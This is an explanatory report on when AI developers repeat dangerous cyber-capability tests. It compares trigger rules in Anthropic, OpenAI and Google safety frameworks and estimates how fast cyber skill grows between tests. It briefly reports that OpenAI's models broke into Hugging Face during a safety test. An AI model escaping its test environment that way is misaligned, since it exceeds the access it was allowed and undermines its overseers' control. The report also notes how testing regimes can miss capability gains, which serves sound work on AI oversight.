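# When to repeat cyber capability tests on an AI model: compute increments, capability changes and knowledge tests as triggers

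## What a re-testing trigger is and what it has to detect

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone do serious harm. Skill at carrying out cyberattacks is one of these. A test result describes one version of a model on one date, though, and developers keep changing a model after they have tested it. They train it further and save new copies, called checkpoints. They apply post-training, the work that follows the initial large training run (pretraining) and that includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. They rewrite the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, plan and act over many steps. They may also raise its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write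 while working on one task. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.)

Even a new checkpoint of the same model can change test results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

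A re-testing trigger is a rule for when a changed model must repeat full dangerous-capability testing. Developers need such a rule because full tests are too slow and expensive to run on every version.

### A quiz and a full test

A quiz takes fewer resources than any other test of cyber ability. A script sends the model questions about security, often multiple choice, and checks the answers against a key. If the model uses 1,000 tokens on each of 1,000 questions, the quiz takes a million tokens and hardly any staff time.

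In a hands-on test, the model must complete a cyber task in a working environment, such as a hacking challenge or a simulated network. AISI keeps a suite of 96 short tasks, the hardest of which require a decade or more of experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models by giving each one five attempts at 70 of these tasks. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, normally with ten runs per model of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

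Somebody has to build these targets. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a set of 50 challenges based on an analysis of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The set is meant to cover every stage of an attack, because existing tests often left out evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access once inside). Targets also need replacing as models learn to solve them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of one testing company says that making a harder benchmark from unpublished vulnerabilities would mean buying them at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The test environment also has to contain the models. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

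Then comes elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. They try different prompts and scaffolds, fine-tune the model, and work around its refusals. This is skilled manual work, and it sets the pace. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
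- Standard tests, with manual elicitation and some probing by experts, take one to two weeks.
- The most thorough tests, in which specialists play the attacker at length, can take several weeks.

Real cases fit that scale. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also reports that Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 for several weeks.

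The computing for a re-test can be fairly inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average. At that rate, five attempts at all 96 tasks would cost about $4,800. Ten runs of "The Last Ones" with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at roughly $85 each, add $850. But the cost rises steeply with the length of the task. AISI research summarised in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. At the Opus price, one attempt of two billion tokens would cost $1,700, and testers need many attempts. Some outside testers also told Axios that they now get days with a new model, down from weeks.

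### Effective compute

One family of triggers rests on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. More compute has generally meant more capable models, so a large increase since the last test is a reason to test again. Raw compute understates the change, however, because better algorithms and data get more out of the same number of operations. Effective compute corrects for this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the usual formula:

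effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose the last fully tested model took 10²⁵ operations to train. Its successor takes 2 × 10²⁵, which is 2× the raw compute, and its training recipe needs half as many operations for the same result, which is 2× the algorithmic efficiency. The successor's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵, the amount the old recipe would have needed to produce an equally good model, so the increment is 4×. Quadrupling the raw compute with the old recipe would give the same increment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 3× the compute and 3× the efficiency make a 9× "effective scaleup".

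The developer can count the raw compute, but researchers have to estimate the efficiency gain from small training runs or from the record of past models. Measuring it directly would require training the large model again with the old recipe, which nobody does.

Developers can use small training runs to estimate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new recipe with C/f(C) operations matches the old recipe with C. The gain can therefore depend on scale. In the paper's comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the gain was about 8× at a modest level of performance and 29× at a more demanding one. A set of improvements whose separate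 gains multiply to 21.7× delivered only 7.9× together. A developer who measures techniques one at a time on small models can therefore underestimate their combined gain, because gains can grow with scale, or overestimate it, because gains can overlap.

The record of past models gives even looser answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale and fitted the line

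capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the capability that a proportional increase in compute buys and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, work out at about 6× a year. The range runs from 1× to 50×, largely because k is so hard to pin down.

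If a developer has doubled its raw compute in the six months since its last full test, its effective compute has grown 2× at the bottom of that range, 4.9× at the central estimate and 14× at the top. A rule set at 4× would not yet require a new test in the first case, but in the third the test would be long overdue. A developer knows its own recipes, so it should be able to estimate its effective compute more precisely than this industry-wide range allows, though not perfectly. Epoch AI points out that none of the published estimates fully captures gains from post-training, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

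### Five families of trigger

Written rules about when to re-test a model are based on a few ideas. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces many of these rules.

A **compute increment** is a fixed multiple of effective compute since the last full test; published rules have used 2×, 4× and 6×. It can serve as an early trigger because the developer knows the planned compute before training begins and can count the operations as the run proceeds. Counting takes almost no effort, but estimating efficiency requires some small training runs. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead derives the increment from performance. The developer measures how much better the new pretrained model performs on relevant tasks, then estimates how much extra compute the earlier model would have needed to do as well. This method requires a checkpoint to test, and it is essentially a performance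 measurement expressed in units of compute.

A **capability delta** is the measured change in benchmark score (performance on a standard set of tasks) between the last fully tested version of a model and a new one. Measuring it requires a checkpoint and, for automated benchmarks, a few days. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model that has had no fine-tuning, so useful results tend to come late in training. It also warns that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, without scoring higher on the usual benchmarks. To compare two versions fairly, a developer uses the same scaffold and token budget for both, so the delta excludes any gains from a new scaffold or a bigger budget.

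A **change event** trigger requires a test whenever a listed change occurs, whatever its measured effect. Typical examples are new post-training, a new scaffold and new tool access. The developer knows about these changes as soon as they are planned, and checking the list takes almost no effort. But the list doesn't separate trivial updates from serious ones, so every listed change leads to more testing. AISI would also count some events outside the developer's control, such as someone else releasing a better agent framework, which can make an unchanged model suddenly more capable without any notice to the developer.

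A **calendar interval** requires a new test after a set time. It takes no work to monitor, and the date is known in advance. It covers changes that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic, for example, set its trigger at six months of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements because it had no metric for their effect.

A **knowledge screen** is a question-and-answer test of security knowledge that takes few resources to run and is used to decide whether more demanding tests are needed. It requires little more than a checkpoint that can answer questions. During training, a developer can get a rough substitute by computing perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next token, on security texts. A screen is a special case of comparing scores, limited to one subject and to what a model can state rather than do. AISI considers it a key open question how far results from less demanding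 tests can stand in for results from more demanding ones. The obvious danger is false negatives, where a test misses a capability the model has.

### Misses, false alarms and late alarms

A trigger can fail in three ways. In a miss, it does not fire even though capability has changed enough to matter. In a false alarm, it fires even though capability has not changed that much. In a late alarm, it fires correctly but too late, after the model has reached the level at which stronger protections were due or after the public already has access to it. Developers guard against late alarms with a safety margin (also called a "safety buffer"), a gap between the score that raises an alarm and the capability level they regard as dangerous.

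Figures for these failures are rare. Ho and colleagues produced some by simulating AI progress that suddenly doubles in speed and running a detector on the resulting benchmark scores. With a moderate amount of noise, the detector took two to three months to detect the change. On simulated histories with no speed-up, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. These numbers do not carry over to any developer's trigger, because the detector tracked the trend of a whole field rather than one model, and Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc. But a developer's trigger involves the same trade-off, since a more sensitive setting catches changes sooner but also raises more false alarms, which take up the time of scarce expert testers.

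*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also raises the problem of late testing. It criticises Google DeepMind's approach of re-assessing a model when its capabilities have materially increased, because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the protections can handle. It recommends testing at regular, frequent intervals instead. This only partly solves the problem, since a change made the day after a scheduled test goes untested until the next one.

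Firing on time is not enough either, because the full test may itself fail to find the danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this with a single scale of danger. Let y\* be the threshold that matters, y the model's true level, and r the sensitivity of the available tests, which can vary along the scale. The chance that testing misses the crossing is

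exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y\* to y

If r is constant, the chance of a miss is exp(−r(y − y\*)). When the AI model first crosses the threshold, the exponent is zero and a miss is certain. The chance falls to 37% when the model is 1/r past the threshold, and to 14% at 2/r. Real tests do not fit this neatly on one scale, but the formula shows why some delay remains even under constant testing. Triggers can also miss changes. If a trigger fires for 80% of dangerous changes and the test then finds 86% of those, about 69% of dangerous changes are detected.

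### One model in January and in June

The following invented case includes all five families. A developer runs a full cyber test on a model in January. By June, the model has 1.5× the effective compute, new reinforcement learning on coding, a new scaffold and ten times the token budget. Its score on a security quiz has risen from 82% to 83%.

| Trigger | Reading in June | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
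| Compute increment | 1.5× | No, whether the rule says 2×, 4× or 6× |
| Capability delta | Unknown until someone runs the benchmarks | Depends on the benchmarks and the test conditions |
| Change event | New post-training, new scaffold, larger token budget | Yes, if the list includes any of them |
| Calendar interval | Five months | Not under a six-month rule; a three-month rule fired in April |
| Knowledge screen | Up one percentage point | No |

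The quiz result provides almost no evidence of a change. A score of 82% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance alone could account for the rise. The capability delta could be large or small depending on the test. A coding benchmark would probably detect the effect of the reinforcement learning, whereas a general test run with January's scaffold and budget might show almost no change.

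The token budget is the easiest change to overlook because it leaves the model untouched, and a list of change events that covers only training and tools would miss it. But AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, and a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings.

A full test in June would show which triggers have failed. If the model now gets through networks that stopped it in January, the compute increment and the knowledge screen have both missed the improvement. If it does no better than before, the change event was a false alarm, and the developer has spent several weeks of expert time on a test that found no improvement.

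## What developers' frameworks and regulations say about when to test again

A developer deciding whether to spend those weeks of expert time in June would first consult its own published framework. The largest AI companies have issued these frameworks since 2023, and each one sets out when a model must be tested again for dangerous capabilities. The companies wrote the rules for themselves and have rewritten them several times, so the successive versions are a reasonable record of what they thought workable. Each company uses the same trigger for every danger it tracks, from biological weapons to hacking, and the consequences for cyber testing depend on the trigger's exact wording.

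### Multiples and months, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It called for new tests after every 4× increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from post-training. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) set a 2× threshold in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's models, followed in May 2024. It called for tests after every 6× increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

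OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. It gave two examples of when this would apply, an increase of more than 2× in effective compute and a "major algorithmic breakthrough". These overlap, since a better algorithm raises effective compute by definition, but OpenAI may have been thinking of advances whose efficiency nobody had measured yet. Read literally, the promise makes even a small change in capability a reason to test again, with the 2× increase as a backstop. Google wrote only that it was "aiming" to test at its intervals. It planned to have its framework running by early 2025 and published version 2.0 that February, so the 6× rule may have had little time in use.

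Google gave no reason for choosing 6×, and OpenAI gave none in the passage that contains the 2× figure. Anthropic explains in its later changelog why it changed the time limit, but not why it chose 4×. The choice of multiple greatly affects the workload. As effective compute grows a hundredfold, a 2× rule requires six rounds of full tests, a 4× rule requires three, and a 6× rule requires two.

Google did explain how the multiple and the safety margin fit together. It wanted early-warning tests to flag a model while it was still at least 6× in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the tests flag it from 10 units. A model tested at 9.9 units isn't flagged, and its next test is due at 59.4, just below the dangerous level. If the tests flagged models only from 20 units, a model that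 passed at 19 could grow to 114 units, almost twice the dangerous level, before its next test. The margin therefore has to be at least as large as the increment. Anthropic's first policy paired a 4× increment with a 6× margin. In the same example, the next test would come at 39.6 units, which leaves a factor of 1.5 in effective compute for running the tests and putting protections in place.

Google also said that a 6× increase in effective compute roughly corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common practice of increasing model size and training data by the same factor. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so with 6× the compute, each can grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

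### What Anthropic found after a year

Anthropic (2026) lists where it had fallen short of the first version of its policy by October 2024. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, using the extra time to improve elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

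The three-day delay matters less than the effect of the schedule on test quality. Anthropic writes in its changelog that the three-month interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The rule kept tests on or near schedule but made them somewhat less effective at detecting capabilities. Anthropic extended the interval to six months.

In one unnamed domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the 6× safety margin, and it conceded that its techniques could not predict a margin with confidence. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and judged the risk small as long as capabilities rise fairly smoothly with scale. The October 2024 version dropped the 6× figure and kept the 4× increment. A developer can still use the increment to decide when to test, but without a known margin it has no assurance that it will test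 a model before the model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's 4× increment and six-month limit lasted until February 2026, when the company rewrote its whole policy. OpenAI had replaced its rule in April 2025, and the current version of Google's framework has no multiple either. The companies stopped using the multiples without settling whether they were small enough, a question the next section covers.

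### Automated tests often, experts on request

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits testing into two layers. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance at which the model may have reached the dangerous level. "Deep dives" gather further evidence to check the automated results. For example, experts may attack the system by hand, or an outside organisation may run a long and expensive study.

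OpenAI says it made the change because advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so better models come out more often and full manual testing cannot keep up. The same observation counts against using any compute increment as a trigger, because training compute will lag behind capability if capability can rise without much extra training. OpenAI does not apply this argument to its old 2× rule, but the new framework is consistent with the argument.

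OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model before deployment. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. When the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide that no deep dive is needed. If the automated tests miss a cyber capability, experts may therefore never examine the model. OpenAI also plans "periodic" deep dives to validate the automated tests, but it doesn't set a period. It does not name a knowledge screen as a trigger, though its definition of a scalable evaluation would allow one.

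OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on the company's legal duties, cautions that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. A test used this way must above all avoid missing a model that has reached the threshold, and can tolerate false alarms. As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. It then does not need to keep repeating the tests on later versions, at least until they approach the next threshold.

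As for which changes start the process, the 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. It gives four examples:

- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agentic system, even one for internal use, that substantially raises the frontier of capability
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features
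- an incremental update or a distilled model (a model trained to imitate another) with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

The last example is circular, because the framework calls for measurement only where a small update has brought an unexpected gain, and nobody can know that it has without measuring. The framework's general presumption is also against extra measures. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

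OpenAI defines two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Once a model is High and has safeguards to match, a later gain in hacking skill calls for new tests only if it might bring the model to Critical, so the model could improve a great deal without requiring new tests.

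### Google's check after each post-training run

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google runs a full test, called a "critical capability assessment", on a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the same model go through a "material capability change assessment", which determines whether they need the full test as well. Two versions count as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so a new foundational run normally leads to a full test.

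Google typically carries out the change assessment on various checkpoints when a post-training run ends, comparing the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. This baseline is sensible because small gains accumulate. Ten updates that each improve a score by 3% raise it by 34% in total, but comparing each update with its immediate predecessor would show only a 3% gain each time.

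The assessment draws on four named inputs:

- the version's provenance, or what it derives from
- its size
- its modality, meaning the kinds of input and output it handles
- its performance on general capability benchmarks

Google does a full assessment only if a version has either meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for regarding the model's risks as acceptable. The glossary's example is a version that reaches a critical capability level (Google's term for a dangerous threshold) that its predecessor had not reached. To judge whether the increase could undermine the justification, Google "may" run lightweight versions of its early-warning tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the level.

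A post-training run on security tasks could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its size, modality or general benchmark scores. None of the four inputs measures cyber skill, although provenance might reveal the gain if assessors look closely at the training data. The light tests could detect it, but they are optional. Google describes them as serving the second condition, so, read literally, the framework requires assessors to consider them only after a change shows up in the general inputs. Google's list of inputs is open-ended and its assessors can look further, but the framework doesn't require them to.

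The second condition has another problem. Version 3.1 has only one critical level for cyber, "Cyber uplift level 1", and no lower warning tier like the one it introduced for chemical and biological weapons. Once a model has passed that level, there is no further cyber level to cross, so the glossary's example of a material increase can no longer occur in cyber. Whether a stronger version then needs a full test depends on how much the case for releasing the model relied on its limitations and how much on its safeguards.

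Google still uses a safety margin but no longer gives a number for it. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly before the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for that margin, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

### Anthropic's judgement leaves out cyber

Anthropic's current rule also depends on a comparison, though a looser one. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy gives no number for "significantly" and names no benchmark.

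The policy lists the risks that such earlier analyses must have covered: chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. Cyber is not on that list or in the policy's table of capability thresholds. A second rule applies to models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before, but this rule covers only misalignment and automated research. A model that was much better at hacking but otherwise ordinary would therefore trigger neither rule. If a model were better at everything, it would trigger the first rule, but Anthropic could comply by analysing only the listed risks.

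The policy still sets a calendar interval for publication, requiring Anthropic to issue a Risk Report every three to six months with evaluation results for each of its publicly deployed models. A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could wait about seven months to appear in one, unless it triggered its own analysis. Version 3.4 does not commit Anthropic to repeating cyber tests. The dangers it lists are a minimum, however, and Anthropic may add cyber to a report or test for it outside the policy.

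### What European and Californian law adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California has its own law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both, so it is a good guide to what a developer thinks the rules require in practice.

For models subject to the EU act, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risks and updating the model's report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Google's second condition has similar wording, probably because both companies took it from the European code.

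OpenAI also decides once every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It need not do so if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exemption assumes that any change in capabilities has been measured, but the six-month check does not specify how.

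Lighter tests could fill this gap. OpenAI states that it "may from time to time" run them at trigger points such as the release of an updated model, or when it has reason to think that a model's risk profile has changed. The results would show whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. As in Google's arrangement, lighter tests would indicate when fuller ones are needed, and both documents make the lighter tests optional.

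The document describes California's law mainly as a duty to publish. OpenAI must have a framework describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, and must issue transparency reports on its models. OpenAI does not tie a re-testing interval to the law. The law defines harm much more broadly than the company's *Preparedness Framework* does. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in the framework. This difference has limited effect for cyber, because OpenAI describes the upper two of its three legal risk tiers in almost the same words as High and Critical.

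### Scaffolds, tools and token budgets

A developer can prepare for new scaffolds by testing the model with the best one available, or it can treat a new scaffold as a reason to test again. Most of the written rules favour the first approach. OpenAI tests with its best scaffolds, at the highest-capability settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Google tries to test with the scaffolding and inference compute that people are likely to use with the model. The 2024 version of its framework had already defined a model's capabilities to include whatever foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding would bring out.

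This avoids a re-test for every new tool as long as the forecast holds. OpenAI admits that the forecast may not hold. The company regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

The texts give less support to the second course. OpenAI's examples of changes that call for a new test include significant new features and new agentic systems, which would cover many added tools, and its legal framework mentions integrations. Google's change assessment typically begins when a post-training run ends, so a new scaffold on an unchanged model would not normally start one. Google relies on monitoring after release to catch such cases. None of the companies' examples includes a larger token budget.

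### The revision OpenAI promised

OpenAI plans to change its *Preparedness Framework* again. In August 2026, the company announced new safety practices after its models broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite of the framework was under way. OpenAI's own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is less definite and says the company will "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

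The revision is later than OpenAI expected. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra Critical under the existing framework.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, is the best indication of where the rules are heading. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it is working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would make each run a change event and require the check during training instead of just before release. Developers might not have to repeat cyber tests, since safety documentation can rest on other evidence, such as how well they have contained the model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*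 set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* still appears to be current.

### The rules side by side

The invented model from the previous section shows how much the rules have changed. By June, the old three-month limits would already have required new tests, but the six-month limit and the compute multiples would not. Today Google would run a change assessment because of the model's new reinforcement learning, and would run a full test only if both conditions held. OpenAI would have to decide whether the update had a plausible chance of crossing a threshold, and Anthropic's policy would not require a cyber test. An auditor could have checked compliance with the old limits from dates and compute records, but the new rules depend on judgements that only the developer is in a position to make.

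| Rule | Date | Trigger family | Do scaffolds and tools count? | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 4× effective compute, three-month limit | September 2023 | Compute increment, calendar interval | Only through the time limit | No, changed October 2024 |
| OpenAI: more than 2×, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | December 2023 | Compute increment, change event | Not named as triggers | No, replaced April 2025 |
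| Google: 6×, and three months of fine-tuning progress | May 2024 | Compute increment, calendar interval | Foreseeable scaffolding counts as part of a model's capability | No, absent from version 3.1 |
| Anthropic: 4×, or six months of post-training improvements | October 2024 | Compute increment, calendar interval | Only through the time limit | No, replaced February 2026 |
| OpenAI: scalable evaluations for covered deployments, deep dives on request | April 2025 | Change event, capability delta | Yes, in the tests and as significant new features or agentic systems | Apparently, with a revision promised |
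| Google: material capability change assessment | April 2026 | Change event (a post-training run), then capability delta | In the full test, but not as triggers | Yes, in version 3.1 |
| OpenAI: report updates under the EU code | May 2026 | Change event, six-month check | Yes, if integrations materially increase risk | Yes, in the May 2026 text |
| Anthropic: "significantly more capable" model, with cyber not among the listed risks | July 2026 | Capability delta by judgement, calendar interval for reports | Not named | Yes, in version 3.4 |

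## How much a model can change between two tests

A re-testing trigger is safe only if the capability a model gains before the next test takes effect is smaller than the safety margin. The old 2×, 4× and 6× rules limited one part of that gain, the growth in effective compute. Other improvements use up the same margin. If a developer converts every gain into a multiple of effective compute, the condition for a model that only just passed its last test is

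N × U × D × E < M

- N is the increment, the growth in effective compute that sets off the next test.
- U is the uncounted gain, meaning whatever new scaffolds, tools, token budgets and unmeasured post-training add.
- D is the growth during the delay, from the moment the trigger fires until the developer has test results and working protections.
- E is the elicitation shortfall, the factor by which the last test understated the model.
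- M is the safety margin, the distance from the alarm level to the dangerous level.

U, D and E each equal 1 when they have no effect. In Anthropic's first policy (N = 4, M = 6), the spare factor of 1.5 had to cover all three, so a new scaffold worth 1.6× alone would have broken the condition. Google's 2024 rule, at its minimum margin, left no spare factor. A developer can hold D at 1 by pausing training and keeping the model in-house until the results arrive. U and E are harder to control, because the developer learns their size only by testing.

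The condition also assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. If it rises in steps, no multiple of compute corresponds to a fixed amount of capability, so M has no stable value.

### How long an increment lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a model takes 12 × ln N / ln g months to reach an N× increment. If raw compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, g is 9, and the model reaches a 2× increment after about 3.8 months, a 4× increment after 7.6 and a 6× increment after 9.8. At 81× a year, these times halve to 1.9, 3.8 and 4.9 months. The spare factor of 1.5 in Anthropic's arrangement lasts 2.2 months at the slower rate and 1.1 at the faster one, and the most thorough tests can take several weeks of that time.

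Both growth rates are illustrative, but they fall well inside the range of 4× to 200× a year implied by Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimates if raw compute doubles every six months. A 4× increase would take a year at the slowest rate in that range and three months at the fastest.

One advantage of a compute increment over a calendar interval is that it triggers a test sooner when compute grows faster. With tests every six months, compute growing at 9× a year increases 3× between tests, well within a 6× margin. At 81× a year, it increases 9×, and the model passes the dangerous level before anyone tests it.

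### How fast cyber skill grows in the meantime

Effective compute is an indirect measure of the cyber skill that concerns the developer. A more direct measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a given probability. AISI calculates horizons at 80% success and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

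In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster pace doesn't depend on one outlier.

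Other groups have found similar figures using different tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and measured horizons at 50% success. It found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Peters's earlier *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), which he called a rough research note, estimated a doubling time of about five months from five benchmarks. For largely software tasks, a broader field than cyber, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

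The table shows how much longer the tasks would become while a developer waits for each increment, if effective compute grows 9× a year.

| Increment | Months until it fires | Task length if it doubles every 5.7 months (Lyptus, cyber) | Every 4.7 months (AISI, cyber) | Every 3.6 months (METR, largely software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.8 | 1.6× | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| 4× | 7.6 | 2.5× | 3.1× | 4.3× |
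| 6× | 9.8 | 3.3× | 4.2× | 6.6× |

Suppose a developer sets its alarm at four-hour tasks and regards twelve-hour tasks as dangerous, a margin of 3×. A 4× increment in effective compute would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by less than 3× at the Lyptus rate, slightly more than 3× at AISI's and clearly more than 3× at METR's. This is only an illustration, because it combines an invented growth rate for one developer with trends across many developers' models, and nobody has shown that quadrupling effective compute lengthens cyber tasks by these amounts. If effective compute grew 81× a year and the doubling times stayed the same, each factor in the table would shrink to its square root.

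A margin based on a trend can soon become too small, as AISI's revision of its own estimate shows. In November, AISI estimated that task length doubled every eight months. Three months later, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. This raises the expected growth in task length over a six-month interval between tests from 1.7× to 2.4×, so a developer who relied on the November figure would have needed a new margin.

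### Steps that an average hides

These doubling times are averages, and a particular model can be well ahead of the trend. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed far above its earlier trends, and it could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated break. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. At the central estimate, Mythos Preview's lead over the trend would have exceeded a margin that allowed for six months of average progress, even without counting any ordinary progress since its predecessor's test.

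An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, so part of the increase in scores came between two versions of the same model. A developer who tested the early checkpoint and treated the April version as a minor update would have missed that increase.

The size of the step also depended on the skill. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack) but was much less sure about vulnerability discovery (finding the weaknesses). Companies using Mythos Preview reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. A testing interval that is short enough for one cyber skill can therefore be too long for another.

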